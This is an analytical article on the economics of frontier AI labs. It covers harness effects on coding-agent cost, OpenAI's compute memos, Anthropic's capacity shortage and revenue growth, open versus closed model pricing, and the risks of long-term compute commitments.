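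It is unclear how much a lab gains by building its own harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code on an earlier version of SWE-Bench Pro. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex gave Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 no significant benefit over METR's own general-purpose harnesses. People mostly check in on Claude Code and Codex as they work, whereas METR's agents work alone.

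The harness often affects the cost of a solved task more than the success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) found that the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40-fold between harnesses, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. Arjmandi estimates that the neutral harness cost about 1.2 times as much per solved task as OpenAI's own and 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as Anthropic's, though the Anthropic figure is uncertain because some usage records are missing. A lab with an efficient harness can therefore offer a lower price, or a higher usage limit for the same price, without improving its model.

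### OpenAI's two memos

In December 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said some AI companies were taking too much risk with their spending. OpenAI defended its approach in a memo to investors on April 8, 2026, with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". According to Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI put its capacity at 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and Anthropic's at 1.4 GW. OpenAI expected Anthropic to reach 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027, and planned to have 30 GW itself by 2030.

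OpenAI wrote that this gap mattered because "compute is now a product constraint". A lab without enough chips has to limit customers' usage, raise prices or accept outages. It may also have to delay a new product that needs a lot of inference. OpenAI said its capacity let it serve hundreds of millions of people and be more generous to software developers.

OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, made a similar argument in a second memo. She called Anthropic's smaller purchases of compute a "strategic misstep" and argued for a broad platform. A customer that uses one company's chatbot, coding agent and developer tools has more to replace if it switches, so a broad platform could keep customers even when a rival has a better model.

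OpenAI had good reason to stress capacity that week. Anthropic had just announced a more powerful model, Mythos, and an annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $30 billion. It was also considering a public offering, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected partners, citing safety, but some observers doubted that it had enough compute to offer such a large model more widely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*. OpenAI had problems expanding too, and that same week it paused a data center project in the United Kingdom, blaming regulation and energy costs.

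### Anthropic's shortage and its sales

OpenAI was right that Anthropic was short of capacity. Kim wrote at the time that Claude often went down because of high demand, and Amodei later said that usage had grown far faster than the company had planned. Anthropic responded by signing large deals with Google and Broadcom, Amazon, and SpaceX. The outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026 are well above the 3 to 4 GW in OpenAI's memo.

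Because Anthropic bought late, it spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter. It has not said how large a premium it paid, but if long-term contracts would have cost half as much, it overpaid by $2.5 billion, or about 15% of its revenue for the quarter. Nolan reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, it still made a profit, but its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

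Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue despite the shortage. The table shows their revenue run rates. The first two rows draw on *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and OpenAI's figure for 2025 is the combined total minus Anthropic's share.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | About $21 billion |
| July–August 2026 | $65 billion | Over $40 billion |
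| End of September | $71 billion | About $50 billion |
| Latest figure | $81 billion (end of October) | About $50 billion (end of November) |

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October, and 11,900 customers were paying it more than $100,000 a year, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). OpenAI's growth had stalled by then, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

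The third quarter was closer. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, while Anthropic's rose by 47% to $17 billion. Some of Anthropic's revenue goes to cloud companies that sell Claude. One analyst counts those payments and the compute for free users as direct costs, which together come to about a fifth of revenue. Subtracting all of that from Anthropic's revenue and nothing from OpenAI's would still leave Anthropic more than $3 billion ahead.

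Anthropic also earned more per dollar of compute spending, taking in about $1.70 for every dollar of its $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure bill. OpenAI would have earned about 80 cents per dollar if it spent $12.5 billion that quarter, the quarterly average of its planned spending for 2026. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's actual bill may have differed from that average, and both companies' totals include research. But the gap fits their different customers, since OpenAI serves a huge public, including people who pay nothing, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and paying subscribers.

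The two companies' best models score about the same on Epoch AI's index, so a general lead in capability can't explain the difference in revenue. A lead in coding explains it better. You and Bye date the surge in revenue to late 2025, when coding agents seemed to reach a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. A lab may therefore need the best model only for the work customers pay most for, provided it also has enough chips to serve them.

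Wide distribution has so far mattered less in the business market. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic receive 86% of corporate spending on AI, up from 67% a year earlier. Google can offer Gemini to far more people than Anthropic can reach directly, but it shares the remaining 14% with every other supplier. These figures may understate Google's position, because a company that gets Gemini as part of its office software may not count it as AI spending. Distribution probably matters more in the consumer market, where people often ask questions that many models answer well.

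### Are models interchangeable?

In a leaked memo of April 2023, titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", a Google researcher argued that no lab could stay ahead commercially, because free open models were improving so quickly that people would not keep paying for restricted ones. In business, a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. If models are interchangeable, competition should push their price down to the cost of running them, which is also falling quickly.

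Sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, support both sides of the argument. Nicolas gives these figures for paid use in 2026:

| | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Open models' share of tokens | 32% | 70% |
| Price per million tokens, closed models | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Price per million tokens, open models | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Closed models' price as a multiple of open models' | 4.3× | 6.2× |

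Most tokens now come from open models, as the Google memo would suggest, but closed models still received 72% of the money in October. Nicolas concludes that leading labs have an advantage that they keep renewing. By his count, OpenAI and Anthropic typically release a new top model every eight weeks, while open models need three or four months to catch up with an old one. That delay is at the low end of published estimates, so the labs may have more time than he assumes.

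The widening price ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. The shares and prices in the table imply that closed models received about 90% of spending in January, so their share of spending has fallen by almost 20 points. The price ratio could also be rising because open models compete harder with each other. Any hosting company can sell the same open weights, which pushes their price toward cost, but only the developer and its partners can sell a closed model.

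The value of the task helps explain how both markets can exist. Suppose a better model succeeds with probability p₁ and costs c₁ per attempt, while a cheaper one succeeds with probability p₂ and costs c₂. For a task worth V dollars, the better model is the better buy when

V × (p₁ − p₂) > c₁ − c₂

If the better model succeeds 90% of the time and costs $2 per task, and the cheaper one succeeds 80% of the time and costs 30 cents, the better model is worth buying only when success is worth more than $17. A small lead can therefore be very valuable in programming or law and nearly worthless for sorting emails. The threshold rises as the cheaper model catches up, reaching $85 when that model succeeds 88% of the time.

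Price competition already affects the leaders. Anthropic says lower prices on new models and discounts to customers reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, so the cuts reduced its growth by about a tenth.

### From revenue to compute and back

You and Bye describe a "compute feedback loop", in which a better model brings in more revenue, which the lab spends on more compute to help build an even better model. The loop can work even if customers choose purely on quality, because revenue from a small lead today helps fund the next one. It also helps explain how Anthropic, with revenue from its success in coding, nearly caught up with OpenAI's spending on compute.

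Labs also have to sign contracts for data centers years before they know how much customers will want. Suppose a lab has revenue of $10 billion, expects it to triple within a year, and commits to spending 60% of the expected $30 billion, or $18 billion, on compute. If revenue only doubles, compute takes up 90% of it. If revenue grows by half, compute costs more than the lab's entire revenue. A lab that plans for revenue to double must turn away customers or pay more for short-term capacity if demand triples. Anthropic ended up buying too little compute, although Amodei had worried about buying too much.

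Anthropic has since made commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Of that, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. Those payments average about $108 billion a year, a third more than the company's $81 billion revenue run rate in October. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that Anthropic also warns investors in its filing that growth may slow sharply.

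You and Bye think growth could slow if the recent surge came mainly from companies adopting coding agents for the first time. ChatGPT produced a similar surge in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold, and revenue then grew threefold the next year. Growth would last longer if each improvement opened up new kinds of work, such as large projects or office jobs outside programming.

The loop can also fail between compute and the next model. OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic in 2025 but lost the lead in revenue, partly because Anthropic used its compute better for the work customers valued most. A rival can also catch up without earning as much if methods spread quickly.

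Investors could also interrupt the loop by withdrawing money before the revenue arrives. AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. Lower share prices make it more expensive for labs and cloud companies to raise money for data centers, and banks may charge more for loans backed by a lab's promise to rent the centers.

OpenAI looks more exposed to this than Anthropic in the short run. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI is still far from profitable, so it depends more on outside money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, which could cover more than a year of its average commitments through 2030 without any revenue. Over a longer period, Anthropic's contracts are a larger risk. Its revenue run rate grew ninefold in ten months as customers took up Claude. Some of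 them could switch to a better or cheaper model just as quickly, and Anthropic would still have to pay for the data centers.
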